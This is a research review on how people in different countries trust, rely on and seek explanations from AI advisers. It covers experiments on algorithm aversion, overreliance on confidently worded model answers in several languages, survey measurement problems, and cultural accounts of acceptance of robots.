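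They predicted that the answer would depend on how much a person knew about AI and had used it. People with no background would distrust it, people with a little would trust it too much because they knew enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise its limits, and people with a lot would fall in between. The results followed this pattern, although the aversion among the least experienced was slight. People's general trust in AI, the difficulty of the task and the described competence of the adviser also made a difference.

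Countries can also differ because their people have different amounts of experience with AI, which has little to do with culture. Suppose most people in one country have never knowingly used AI, while most people in another have dabbled in it. The second country would show more automation bias even if the two had exactly the same values. The difference would also change as AI spread. People in the first country would go from too little trust to too much before settling down, and a researcher who surveyed them only once could mistake a stage in this process for a national trait.

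There are two reasons for caution. Horowitz and Kahn could not randomly assign people a background in AI, and people who know a lot about AI probably differ from others in education and age as well. Horowitz and Kahn also chose countries that had published AI strategies, included none in South Asia, Africa or Latin America, and sampled only people in cities in China and Russia.

*From OECD to India* (Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues, 2023) compared 302 people in India, one of the missing countries, with 351 people from member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Nearly three-quarters of the OECD group were in Europe and most of the rest in North America. Participants played a drone operator who had to rescue people or defend them from terrorists. For each decision, they had 30 seconds to choose among three options, which typically involved a trade-off between the best average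 result and the best chance of helping at least one person. Every participant worked with a human expert in one mission and an AI in another.

OECD participants considered the AI more capable than the human expert but less morally trustworthy. Indian participants trusted the human expert more overall. The groups differed most over who was responsible for the outcome. The table shows average ratings derived from the study's estimates, on a scale from 1 (not responsible at all) to 7 (very responsible).

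| Who was responsible | OECD participants | Indian participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| The human expert | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| The AI | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| The AI's programmer | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| The AI's seller | 3.6 | 4.7 |

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people in a collectivist country spread responsibility over everyone who contributed, and that for Indian participants this may include the machine. The table partly fits this idea, but people who share out blame might be expected to keep less of it themselves, and Indian participants held themselves just as responsible as OECD participants did. A general habit of choosing high numbers would also raise most of the Indian ratings, but it would not so easily explain why the gap between the two groups was more than twice as large for the AI as for the human expert. The two groups therefore probably do see the AI's role somewhat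 differently.

OECD and Indian participants both followed the AI as often as the human expert. Both groups ignored the advice in a little under half of their early decisions, but OECD participants followed it more as the game went on, while Indian participants stayed about the same. So people can trust one adviser more than another, and blame them differently, and still follow both equally. A company that wants to know whether users in a country will act on its model's advice should therefore observe what they do, because their ratings of the model may not predict it.

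The groups were not well matched. Agrawal and colleagues recruited them through different online platforms. The Indians were on average ten years older, 81% had studied mathematics (against 36% of the OECD group), and 24% were women (against 58%). Adjusting for these differences did not remove the gaps in trust and responsibility. But neither group resembles its general population, and a sample of mathematically trained Indians who do online piecework is weak evidence of how most Indians would treat an AI.

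### AI authority in India

Other research gives a very different impression of India. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Kapania and colleagues (2022) found that Indian users often treat AI's judgements as correct and safe whatever the stakes. They interviewed 32 people and surveyed 459, of whom 79% indicated that they accepted AI's decisions. They call this *AI authority*, meaning that people let AI influence what they do, and regard this as legitimate, without much evidence of what the system can do. They describe four attitudes that leave users exposed, namely faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude. A user inclined to self-blame, for example, might conclude from a bad answer that she had asked the question badly.

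*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), an interview study of AI in India, identifies several possible sources of this authority. One is the government's promotion of AI. Interviewees said that people saw public AI projects as a modern way to fix old inefficiencies in how the state delivers resources. In a 2019 international survey, Indians were the most likely to call AI exciting, futuristic and mostly good for society. If government promotion is the main source, AI's authority depends heavily on recent policy and publicity, and could fade if the projects disappoint.

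People also accept AI's advice more readily because it seems neutral and free of human involvement. This matters most to people who expect officials to be biased, and it may be reasonable for them to accept a machine's advice instead. The same reasoning should apply outside India. Agrawal and colleagues cite research by Lee and Rich, who argue that minority groups that have faced discrimination in public health may mistrust its human staff and therefore not be averse to algorithms.

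The 2021 study also describes systems in India as unusually opaque, because people cannot see what goes into them, how they work or what results from them. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people turn against an algorithm when they see it make mistakes, and expected people to be more willing to use algorithms whose errors stay hidden. If Indian users rarely learn that a system was wrong, we would expect from the American experiments the kind of acceptance that Kapania and colleagues found, even without any difference in values.

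Kapania and colleagues surveyed only India, so it is hard to tell how distinctive it is. Comparisons between countries give different results depending on the question. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study by Homburg and Merkle in which Indians rated a humanoid robot higher than Americans and Germans did on trust, reliability and expertise. In Agrawal and colleagues' own experiment, where participants could compare an AI with a human expert, Indians preferred the human. These results are compatible, since people may think highly of machines but still prefer human experts.

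### Whether aversion is a Western finding

The experiments do not support the idea that Westerners distrust machines and everyone else accepts them. Both aversion and appreciation first appeared clearly in American samples, and a small change in what people had seen moved them from one towards the other. The mostly Western group in the drone game considered the AI more capable than the human expert, while the Indian group did not. In the nine-country experiment, aversion appeared among people who knew little about AI, and such people live in every country.

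The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that people in India tend to rate AI highly when they judge it on its own. Both the robot study and the AI authority research fit this. But this evidence is about one country and mostly about opinions. It doesn't justify conclusions about everyone outside the West, especially since people in Japan, China and India gave very different answers about their fear of AI in the surveys of delegation.

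A direct test would repeat the admissions experiment in several countries, showing the model's mistakes to only some participants in each. If the aversion were Western, seeing those mistakes would put off Americans and Germans more than Indians and Japanese. The studies by Horowitz and Kahn and by Agrawal and colleagues varied other things, such as whether the adviser was human. They therefore cast doubt on a general Western aversion to machines but don't show whether people in some cultures forgive a machine's errors more readily than people in others.

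### Confident and hedged wording in different languages

Users of chat assistants also have to judge how sure the assistant is, often with little to go on except its wording. Languages differ in how people express doubt. Japanese speakers commonly use hedges such as "I think" or "maybe", while German and Mandarin speakers use more expressions of certainty. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) examines whether these differences affect how people rely on a model.

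The researchers recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Each person saw difficult geography questions, half in English and half in their other language, with the first few words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". They then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Because the same people did the task in both languages, differences in education or personality could not explain a change in behaviour between languages.

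People relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English, whether its wording was weak, moderate or strong. In German, they relied somewhat less on strong wording. Reliance in French hardly differed from English, except that people relied slightly less on plain statements, as they also did in German.

Rathi and colleagues then measured how often models were wrong when they sounded certain, using several thousand exam questions in each language. To estimate the chance that someone would rely on a confident but wrong answer, they multiplied this rate by how often people relied on confident wording. The table gives their results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

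| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on confident wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Confident answers were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated chance of relying on a wrong answer | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The Japanese figure, for example, is 0.79 × 0.15, or about 12%. GPT-4o adapted to Japanese convention. When Rathi and colleagues prompted it to express its level of certainty, 59% of its expressions in Japanese were hedges, compared with about 4% in English. Japanese users discounted these hedges, so the hedging probably protected them less than a developer might expect.

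Discounting hedges may be sensible. If people in Japan hedge out of habit or politeness, a hedge is weaker evidence of doubt than it would be in English. A literal translation of an English warning will then sound weaker than its author intended. When a model's answer is uncertain, the Japanese version may need to make this more explicit, perhaps by specifying what information is missing.

The percentages are out of date because current models make far fewer mistakes on exam questions like these. They also combine people's behavior on geography questions with models' performance on other subjects, so they are only rough estimates of risk. The evidence on how people read hedges should stay valid longer because it concerns language conventions. But it comes from small groups of fluent English speakers, and Japanese speakers with little English might respond differently. Models also rarely express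 doubt unless asked, and people rely on a plain statement even more than on an emphatic one, so for most users, answers that express neither confidence nor doubt may be a bigger problem than badly calibrated hedges.

### Low reliance and well-judged reliance

How often people in a country ignore AI advice does not show how well they judge it. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and two people each follow 60 of them. One chooses at random and follows about 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones. The other checks the answers carefully and follows only right ones.

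Most of the cross-national evidence can't distinguish these two people. The choices in the drone game had no clearly correct answer, so nobody can tell whether the OECD group chose better when it began to follow more of the advice. Rathi and colleagues showed people only the opening words of each reply, so they could respond to its tone but not its content. The aircraft task used by Horowitz and Kahn is more informative because the adviser's identification of each aircraft is either right or wrong.

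People can trust a machine's advice too much or too little. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) in which people who followed AI's recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who engaged with the reasoning. Sunstein and Gaffe also note that algorithm appreciation can be sensible in some cases and a mistake in others. The 79% acceptance of AI authority in India would be no problem if the systems were nearly always right, but it leaves people badly exposed when they are wrong.

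Scepticism can do just as much harm. Logg and colleagues gave some of their estimation tasks to national security professionals who make forecasts regularly. These experts gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made their answers less accurate.

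## How much of the difference between countries is culture

Suppose a survey finds that 70% of people in one country would let an AI doctor diagnose them, but only 40% in another. Differences in the countries' populations, their institutions or how the survey worked in each place could produce this gap even if people in both countries had identical values, so the gap may not be cultural.

### How a gap can arise without different values

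If older or better-educated people see AI differently, a country with more of them will have a different average view. The direction of the difference depends on the question. Pew found that older people were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI in most countries, but Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues (2024), in *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?*, found older people more willing than younger people to accept algorithms in government. Experience with AI also varies between countries, and as the aircraft experiment suggested, two countries at different stages of adoption may rely on AI differently for that reason alone.

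People may welcome AI because they trust their institutions to govern it, or because they distrust human officials and hope a machine will be less corrupt. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) describes both possibilities in its analysis of answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey that now asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity. If both occur, a high-trust country and a low-trust one could have the same average answer for opposite reasons. The survey cannot show which reason applies, because it does not ask whether people want AI to replace a particular institution.

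Online panels miss people who are rarely or never online. In a rich country this excludes few adults, but in a poorer one it can exclude much of the population. So a gap between Egypt and France may partly be a gap between better-off Egyptians and ordinary French people. Yankouskaya and colleagues accept that their 35-country survey probably has too many urban, educated and digitally skilled respondents, which may have inflated willingness. Weighting by age and gender does not solve this, since a young woman who belongs to a panel may have little in common with one who has no internet connection.

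People have different habits when answering questionnaires, which researchers call *response styles*. Some agree with any statement or pick high numbers, while others favour the ends or the middle of a scale. Suppose that 45% of people in each of two countries would really let an AI doctor diagnose them, but in one country a fifth of respondents agree with everything. That country's figure becomes 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.56, creating a false 11-point gap. Researchers can reduce the problem by mixing statements for and against AI, so that habitual agreement cancels out. Comparing rankings of jobs instead of scores also helps, but it removes real differences in overall fear or willingness as well as false ones.

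Even the list of possible answers can create a gap between countries. The World Values Survey lets people answer that they have not heard of AI, and 4,730 did so, but none of them were in Morocco or Singapore. Flanders and Nungsari suspect that the questionnaire or its translation may differ in such places. How researchers classify people who answered "don't know" also changes the estimated share of people with an opinion, by as much as 32 percentage points in one country.

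### Whether a question measures the same thing everywhere

A questionnaire has *measurement invariance* if people with the same attitude give the same answers whichever country they live in. Researchers test for it in stages. They first check that the questions group together in the same way in each country (configural invariance), then that each question is equally sensitive to the underlying attitude (metric invariance), and finally that people with the same attitude score the same on each question (scalar invariance). A questionnaire that passes the metric test but fails the scalar one is like a pair of thermometers, one in Celsius and one in Kelvin. Their degrees are the same size but their zero points differ, so a rise of 10 degrees means the same on both, but a reading of 20 does not. With such a questionnaire, researchers can compare how attitudes relate to other things, such as age,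 in different countries, but they can't tell which country has the higher average.

Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) tested a short scale of attitudes to AI on 511 people in Poland, 230 in the United Kingdom and 300 in the United States. Respondents rated from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that AI would improve their life, that it would improve their work, that they would use it in future and that it was positive for humanity. The scale failed the scalar test. On average, Americans scored about half a point higher than Poles on three of the statements, but 1.3 points higher on whether they would use AI in future. Perhaps American employers are adopting AI faster, so an American expects to use it more than a Pole with the same opinion of it. A total score would count this as a difference in attitude. Talik and colleagues advise against using the scale to compare average attitudes in these countries.

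The statement about humanity failed even the metric test. Talik and colleagues think that culture and technological development affect what people consider positive for humanity. Another possible explanation is the translation, since the Polish version adds a second phrase meaning "brings humanity benefits". The translators chose not to check their work by translating it back into the original language, because a translation can match the original word for word and still miss the meaning.

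This result matters for larger surveys such as the World Values Survey, whose question is also about whether AI is good for humanity and which covers countries far less alike than Poland, Britain and the United States. Yankouskaya and colleagues checked that their four questions reflect one general willingness in the combined sample, but this does not show that the questions work the same way in each country.

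The same problem affects the attitudes that researchers use to explain gaps. Most international comparisons of trust rely on the question of whether "most people can be trusted", first used in Germany in 1948. Lin and Gelfand, in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*, argue that it captures a Western form of trust, based on the assumption that strangers are good by nature. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) People who rely on committed relationships instead may trust a great deal and still answer no. Lin and Gelfand report that countries culturally closer to the United States score higher on such measures. A biased question would produce this pattern, but so would Western institutions that made it safer to trust strangers, so the correlation alone does not show that the question is biased. It still suggests caution when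 a study finds that trust explains, or fails to explain, why two countries differ over AI.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

Sidhu and colleagues surveyed about 17,000 people in 16 OECD countries, covering Canada in 2019 and 15 European countries in the spring of 2020. Respondents read eight reasons why a government might use algorithms or AI to make decisions and marked each as acceptable or not. Support ranged from 47% for making decisions faster to 64% for reducing fraud against the government. The share who accepted at least five of the eight reasons ranged from 44% in France to 67% in Italy.

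People within each country disagreed much more than countries differed from each other. Overall, 19% of respondents accepted all eight reasons and another 19% accepted none. Sidhu and colleagues estimate that only about 2% of the variation lies between countries. Part of the rest is political. People on the right were more likely to accept reasons about efficiency, such as better use of public money, while people on the left were more likely to accept reasons about fairness, such as preventing officials' biases from affecting decisions.

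The published results of the 35-country and 20-country surveys allow similar estimates, which are this report's own calculations. Yankouskaya and colleagues' model divides the variation in willingness into three parts, namely differences between countries, differences between people in the same country, and differences between one person's answers about the four roles that the model leaves unexplained. In this kind of model the last part has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The variance between countries is 0.541, and countries and people together account for 0.52 of the total. So:

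- countries and people together: 3.29 × 0.52 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 3.56
- total: 3.56 + 3.29 = 6.85
- country share: 0.541 ÷ 6.85 ≈ 8%

This share is adjusted for trust, gender and the other characteristics in the model, but the unadjusted percentages give a similar result. For the AI doctor, the countries' percentages averaged 45.3%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The variance between countries is therefore 0.12², or 0.0144, which is 6% of the total variance of 0.453 × 0.547, or 0.248. The same calculation gives 8% for the teacher, 9% for the companion and 11% for the mental-health adviser.

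The country share of the variance in fear of AI can be estimated from a simulation by Dong and colleagues. They created 20 imaginary countries, each made up of 500 answers drawn at random from the whole sample, so the countries' averages differed only by chance. The variance of such averages is the variance between individuals divided by 500. The simulated variances ranged from 1.0 to 4.2 for the six jobs. A middle value of 2 implies a variance between individuals of about 1,000, which means people typically differed from the average by about 32 points on the 100-point scale. The variances between the real countries ranged from 13.2 to 37.1. Subtracting 2 for chance and dividing by 1,000 gives a country share of roughly 1% to 4%.

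| Survey | Countries | What people rated | Country share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidhu and colleagues | 16 | Reasons for algorithms in government | About 2% (their estimate) |
| Dong and colleagues | 20 | Fear of AI in six jobs | Roughly 1% to 4% (own calculation) |
| Yankouskaya and colleagues | 35 | Willingness to give AI four roles | About 8% (own calculation) |

These shares are small, but the differences between countries are real, because the countries in the fear survey varied many times more than the simulated ones. The shares are small partly because a single answer is noisy. If we leave out the unexplained differences between one person's four answers, country accounts for about 15% (0.541 ÷ 3.56) of the differences in people's general willingness.

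A country share of 8% is compatible with a 30-point gap between two countries. If 70% of people in one country and 40% in another of equal size would let an AI doctor diagnose them, country accounts for 9% of the variance in their answers. Guessing that everyone is willing would be right 55% of the time, and guessing "willing" only for people in the first country would raise that to 65%. Two people picked at random, one from each country, would give the same answer 46% of the time, and 12% of the time only the person from the more reluctant country would be willing.

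The usefulness of a national average depends on the decision. A 30-point gap between countries matters a great deal to a health service estimating how many patients will refuse an AI diagnosis, but a doctor who wants to know whether a particular patient will refuse should ask that patient.

### Reading individuals off averages

The *ecological fallacy* is inferring what individuals are like from the averages of their groups. A pattern among group averages can be weaker or stronger than the pattern among individuals, or the reverse of it.

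Flanders and Nungsari found that optimism about science and technology was among the best predictors of a favourable view of AI in each of the 24 countries. Yet when they sorted the countries into three groups by their values, the religious and traditional group had the most favourable average view of AI without being especially optimistic about science. A researcher who had only the group averages might wrongly conclude that optimism about science has little to do with whether people within a country approve of AI.

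The opposite happened in Dong and colleagues' survey, where the match between AI's traits and a job's requirements explained 40% of the variation between averages but only 0.4% of the variation between individuals. One reason is that averaging removes most personal differences. If the variance between individuals is about 1,000, the match contributes only 4 of it, and the rest comes from other reasons why one person is more afraid than another. But averages of 500 people vary much less, and if their variance were only 10, the same 4 would be 40% of it.

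The real averages varied more than that, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Fear must also fall more steeply with matching when averages are compared than when individual people are. Differences between jobs, which accounted for much of the 40%, contribute to this steeper fall. Something about a job could make people both demand more of whoever does it and fear AI in it, without either causing the other. The averages therefore do not show that a person who came to see AI as warmer or fairer would become less afraid.

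### Whether a country's mix of people explains its average

Sidhu and colleagues conclude that individual characteristics, including age, education, gender and income, explain most of the variation between countries. That seems to conflict with the 35-country survey, where a gap of nearly 30 points remained after adjustment, but part of the conflict comes from treating two different claims as one.

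All three surveys support the claim that most of the variation lies between people in the same country. A second claim is that countries have different averages because they contain different mixes of people. Researchers can test this by measuring the variance between countries, then adding individual characteristics to the model and seeing how far that variance shrinks. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of support for military AI in nine countries, uses this method. Yankouskaya and colleagues also used it and found that the variance fell from 0.75 to 0.54, or by 28%. The 2% figure from the OECD survey cannot support the second claim by itself, because different mixes of people may not explain even a small gap between countries.

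The effects that Sidhu and colleagues report also look too small to explain the gap between France and Italy. The oldest respondent accepted about 1.2 more of the eight reasons than the youngest. Highly educated people accepted about 0.6 more than less educated people, and women about 0.3 fewer than men. If one country's adults were seven years older on average than another's, and the share who are highly educated were 20 percentage points higher, these differences together would raise the average by about a quarter of one reason, assuming the effect of age is spread evenly over 70 years. That is probably too little to explain a 23-point gap in the share of people who accept at least five reasons.

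The remaining gap in the 35-country survey could also overstate or understate national influence. Yankouskaya and colleagues did not adjust for age, education or income, and doing so might have reduced the gap. But they did adjust for trust in online information and for optimism, which may themselves be partly cultural. If growing up in Egypt makes people more trusting, and trust makes them more willing to see an AI doctor, then adjusting for trust removes part of the effect of culture.

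The choice of countries probably explains some of the difference between the shares of 2% and 8%. Sidhu and colleagues covered only Canada and European countries, which leaves out Egypt, India and others near the top of the 35-country ranking but includes several near the bottom. Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the 35-country analysis with only the European countries. But the range of countries is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Dong and colleagues covered every inhabited continent and still found a share of only 1% to 4%. Response styles may matter too. If habitual agreement is more common in some countries than others, it would have exaggerated the differences in the 35-country survey.

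### Three accounts of East and West

If values explain part of the remaining gap, we need to know which values and where they come from. *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023) offers explanations based on history, religion and exposure for why Asians might accept machines more readily than Westerners.

The historical account begins with animism, the belief that spirits inhabit animals, objects and places, which early societies in both East and West probably shared. Many Eastern traditions kept the idea that humans live alongside other beings with spirits. Western thought came to place humans above everything else on earth, first in the medieval "great chain of being", which ranked all things from rocks up to God, and later in the secular belief that only humans matter for their own sake. Someone with this outlook may see a capable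 machine as an outsider and a rival. Yam and colleagues argue that such habits of thought can persist after people stop holding the beliefs behind them, citing research in China that found people from rice-growing and wheat-growing regions still tend to think differently.

The religious explanation is about what people believe and practise now. In Shinto, divinity is present throughout nature, and more than 80% of Japanese people take part in some Shinto practices. In the Shinto view, a robot can have a place in the world, as a mountain or a pet does. A 400-year-old temple in Kyoto has a robot called Mindar that delivers Buddhist sermons.

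According to the exposure account, people learn their attitudes from the machines they meet in stories and in life. Japanese children grow up with Doraemon, a robotic cat who helps a young boy, while Western audiences have the murderous cyborg of *The Terminator*. Asia also has more industrial robots per worker than Europe or the Americas. In one study, German participants liked and trusted social robots less than Chinese and Korean participants did. In another, Spanish parents were more negative about robot tutors than Korean and Japanese parents were.

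Yam and colleagues also report evidence against the idea that friendly fictional robots are enough to make people like robots. In one comparison, Japanese and American participants both preferred humans to robots and associated robots with weapons, although the Japanese participants had seen more robots in the media and in person. In another, Japanese and European participants had similar attitudes toward robots and similar levels of fear, although the Japanese participants had seen more robots on television and in comics and had met fewer in person.

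Yam and colleagues suggest that the quality of exposure matters as well as the amount, since people who meet real robots also see them fail. This is plausible but makes the account harder to test. If contact can make people either warmer or colder toward robots, researchers can explain any result afterwards unless they decide beforehand which experiences count as good.

Yam and colleagues acknowledge that most of their proposed mechanisms are untested, but different evidence would support each account:

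- If religion matters, Buddhists and Christians in South Korea should respond differently to the same robot, although they watch the same television and visit the same shops.
- If history matters apart from religion, non-religious people in Japan and Germany should still differ when they have had similar experience of machines.
- If exposure matters, the gap should shrink among people with similar experience and change within years as machines spread. Researchers could also randomly assign people to spend time with a robot, which they cannot do with a religion or a history.

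Even a well-supported account of robots might not apply to software, because it is easier to imagine a spirit in a robotic dog than in a credit score. The accounts also fit East Asia better than Asia as a whole. Fear of AI was low in Japan and China, but fear in India was among the highest. Yam and colleagues hardly discuss India beyond one study of engineers. They also do not expect Asians to welcome machines in every role. They suggest that people who feel a Confucian duty to care for their parents may reject robot carers.

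### Values measured directly

Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents from all 24 countries into 11 groups by their values and social position, instead of using country as a stand-in for culture. They did not use respondents' opinions of AI to form the groups. A person could therefore be in the same group as someone from another country but not as a neighbour. The share who considered AI good for humanity ranged from 49.1% to 62.2% across the groups.

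With a range that narrow, the groups can explain very little of the variation between individuals. The most they could explain is about 2%, if half of all respondents belonged to the least favourable group and half to the most favourable (again this report's own calculation). Sorting people into 11 groups discards a lot of detail, and particular attitudes, above all optimism about science, predict opinions of AI better than group membership does. But people with broadly similar values still disagree about AI.

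The same value can also relate to attitudes toward AI differently in different groups. In a secular and moderate group, people further from religious and family authority were more favourable to AI. In a group with high trust in institutions and many civic ties, such people seemed less favourable, although the evidence was weaker. A national score for secularism would average over both groups and could miss the connection in each.

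## Whether people want an explanation, and what it changes

Most people in the surveys and experiments described so far were responding to a machine that gave no reasons. An explanation might have changed their answers, but only if they wanted one, gave it their attention and took it seriously. Researchers study demand for explanations by asking people whether they want one and watching whether they seek one out or pay for it. They study the effect of explanations by giving one to only some people.

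Whether people say they want an explanation may not match whether they seek one out or how it affects them. A patient may say she wants an AI doctor to explain itself, skip the explanation when it is one tap away, and still think better of a machine that offers one. Researchers have compared what people say in many countries, and how explanations affect them in some, but there is hardly any international evidence on whether people seek explanations out.

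### What people say they want

The broadest evidence comes from *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. Staff handed out the questionnaire in 26 languages, with about half of the copies given out in radiology departments. Patients chose between two hypothetical diagnostic AIs. One was highly accurate and reached its decision in a clearly comprehensible way, while the other was more accurate but incomprehensible. Of those who answered, 70.2% chose the comprehensible one.

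Busch and colleagues also asked who should make the diagnosis if the AI were about as accurate as doctors. Most patients (72.9%) wanted doctors to work with the AI and make the final decision, 6.6% wanted doctors to work alone, and 4.4% wanted the AI to work alone. Because the question assumed similar accuracy, these answers don't show that patients would accept more mistakes to have a human decide.

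The table gives the results by continent. The physician column combines patients who wanted physicians to work alone with those who wanted physicians to have the final say.

| Continent | Chose the comprehensible AI | Wanted physicians to decide | Would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 68% | 84% | 36% |
| Asia | 63% | 73% | 55% |
| North America | 80% | 79% | 45% |
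| South America | 81% | 81% | 39% |
| Africa | 72% | 76% | 42% |
| Australia | 73% | 85% | 37% |
| All patients | 70% | 79% | 43% |

A majority of patients on every continent chose the comprehensible AI, but only in Asia would a majority trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision. The results don't consistently show that people who trust AI more feel less need to understand it. Asian patients were the least likely to choose the comprehensible AI, but Europeans, who trusted AI least, were the second least likely.

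Busch and colleagues did not compare countries because hospitals differed too much. Differences between hospitals accounted for about 22% of the variation in patients' attitudes, far more than differences between countries did in the surveys of delegation. Some of the variation between hospitals must reflect differences between countries, but some will reflect how ill the patients were and which of them the staff approached. A few large hospitals with unusual patients could account for much of the gap between Asia and the Americas.

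The wording also made it easy to choose the comprehensible AI. Patients did not know how much accuracy they would be giving up, and the difference between "high" and "higher" sounds small. Someone who would accept one extra wrong diagnosis in a thousand might refuse one in twenty. It was also unclear who would be able to follow the AI's decision, so some patients may have imagined their doctor checking it for them. In an American survey that Busch and colleagues cite, only 42% of patients said they would be uncomfortable with a very accurate AI diagnosis that came without an explanation. The two results are compatible, since a person can prefer an explained diagnosis and still be comfortable with an unexplained one. But they are 28 points apart, more than the gap between any two continents in the table.

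One result suggests that the wish for explanations varies less among patients than trust in AI does. Patients' gender, education, health and knowledge of AI made little difference to whether they chose the comprehensible version. By contrast, 91% of those who called themselves AI experts would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, compared with 36% of those who had never heard of AI. Patients in very good health were also about twice as likely to trust it as those in very poor health.

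People may want explanations for different purposes. Participants in Woodruff and colleagues' workshops thought an explanation could reveal wrong data behind a poor credit score, support an appeal, or expose discrimination in the screening of job applicants. A few worried that medical knowledge would advance more slowly if machines diagnosed strokes without explaining how. Others valued explanations as a sign of respect. The purpose matters when researchers infer what people will do from what they say, because an applicant who suspects a mistake has to read the explanation, while one who wants respect may be content to have been offered it.

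### Whether people seek explanations or pay for them

People who strongly want an explanation may not be willing to pay much for it. *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) reports a survey in which applicants expressed a strong desire for explanations, yet only 25% would have paid more than 20 Australian dollars for their ideal one. One respondent pointed out that people without a job have no spare money to find out why they didn't get one. Another, who would have paid 10 dollars, thought recruiters owed applicants a reply as a courtesy. People may refuse to pay for something because they believe they are entitled to it. Differences in such prices between countries would also partly reflect differences in income.

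In Chan's (2026) *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and made a choice with real consequences: whether a private American lender would make $10,000 loans to both of two unemployed borrowers or only to the one an AI favoured. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, reports that Chan recruited 2,512 people online. The AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Some participants earned a larger bonus if the loans were repaid, while others were paid the same either way.

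In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, participants who saw that the AI had penalised borrowers for being female or non-White were more likely to override it and approve both loans. About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they had the option. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than others to look at the scores and less likely to look at the explanation. In a version that drew attention to possible unfairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation.

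People with money at stake were apparently avoiding the discovery that their profitable choice was unfair. Being busy, or thinking that the score contained everything they needed, is unlikely to fully explain their behavior. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), Chan's registered plan for the study, included a version in which the borrowers differed in whether their phone numbers were odd or even, instead of in race and gender. In that version, the difference between the two groups of participants almost vanished. It also shrank when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial.

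A second experiment found a different reason for low demand, unrelated to guilt. Participants considered a borrower whom an AI had rated as high risk and who had a two-year gap in her employment. They first said what they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap had caused the rating. They then learned that she had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because they now had grounds to distrust the rating if the gap had caused it, whereas the rating might still be right if something else had. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when Chan guided them through this reasoning, and then by 23.7%. So people can undervalue an explanation even when it would help them make a better decision.

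Chan's experiment studied loan officers, who had bonuses to protect. An applicant whom a lender has refused, such as OQ, has no bonus at stake and has good reason to look for discrimination. The experiment therefore shows that the person who uses a system and the person it judges can want very different amounts of information, not that people in general prefer ignorance. The user often decides whether to ask for that information.

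People may pay more for advice that comes with an explanation when they won't learn anything awkward from it. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), participants received free investment advice until the last day, when they had to say what they would pay for it. They would pay more if the adviser came with a general account of how it worked or with information about its performance than with neither. A breakdown of the factors behind the advice had a weaker effect. Performance information is a track record, not an explanation, but participants seem to have valued it at least as much.

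Chan's experiment was set in one country and seems to have no international counterpart. *AI, Complexity, and Explanations* (Andor and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It is a registered plan to test 9,000 people in the United States, Spain and Germany. Another participant or an AI chooses a lottery for them, sometimes with an explanation from the AI, and they decide whether to overrule the choice. The registration lists no results. The experiment would show how people respond to explanations they are given, but not whether they would have asked for them.

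What people avoid learning may well depend on where they live. Chan's participants could guess that an explanation might involve race, a familiar source of unfairness in American lending. An Indian version of the experiment might need to involve caste or religion to produce the same discomfort. If researchers only translated the American version and found less avoidance in India, they could not conclude that Indians wanted explanations more.

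### What happens when people get one

In *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) tested the kind of explanation that European transparency rules are meant to produce. They surveyed nationally representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy. Each person evaluated six systems, used in finance, health, public services, employment, online shopping and digital media. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description made people more willing to delegate decisions to these systems. Boulu-Reshef and Louafi call the increase measurable but modest, and people still worried about privacy.

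Most of the increase seems to have come from more favourable attitudes to the systems, with changes in people's beliefs playing a smaller part. This conclusion is less certain than the overall effect, because researchers can randomly assign explanations but not the attitudes that follow.

The overall result shows that explanations can work in western Europe, but three neighbouring countries with the same EU rules provide only a weak test of culture. Two experiments, one in the Netherlands and one in China, compare more distant cultures. In Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Dutch participants read about an algorithm's involvement in a refused visa application or a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explainability (giving people reasons they can understand) increased trust. Grimmelikhuijsen distinguished this from accessibility (letting outsiders inspect the algorithm). Fang,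 Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the work in China in *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. According to FORRT's catalogue of replications, explainability increased trust there too, but accessibility also mattered, unlike in the original.

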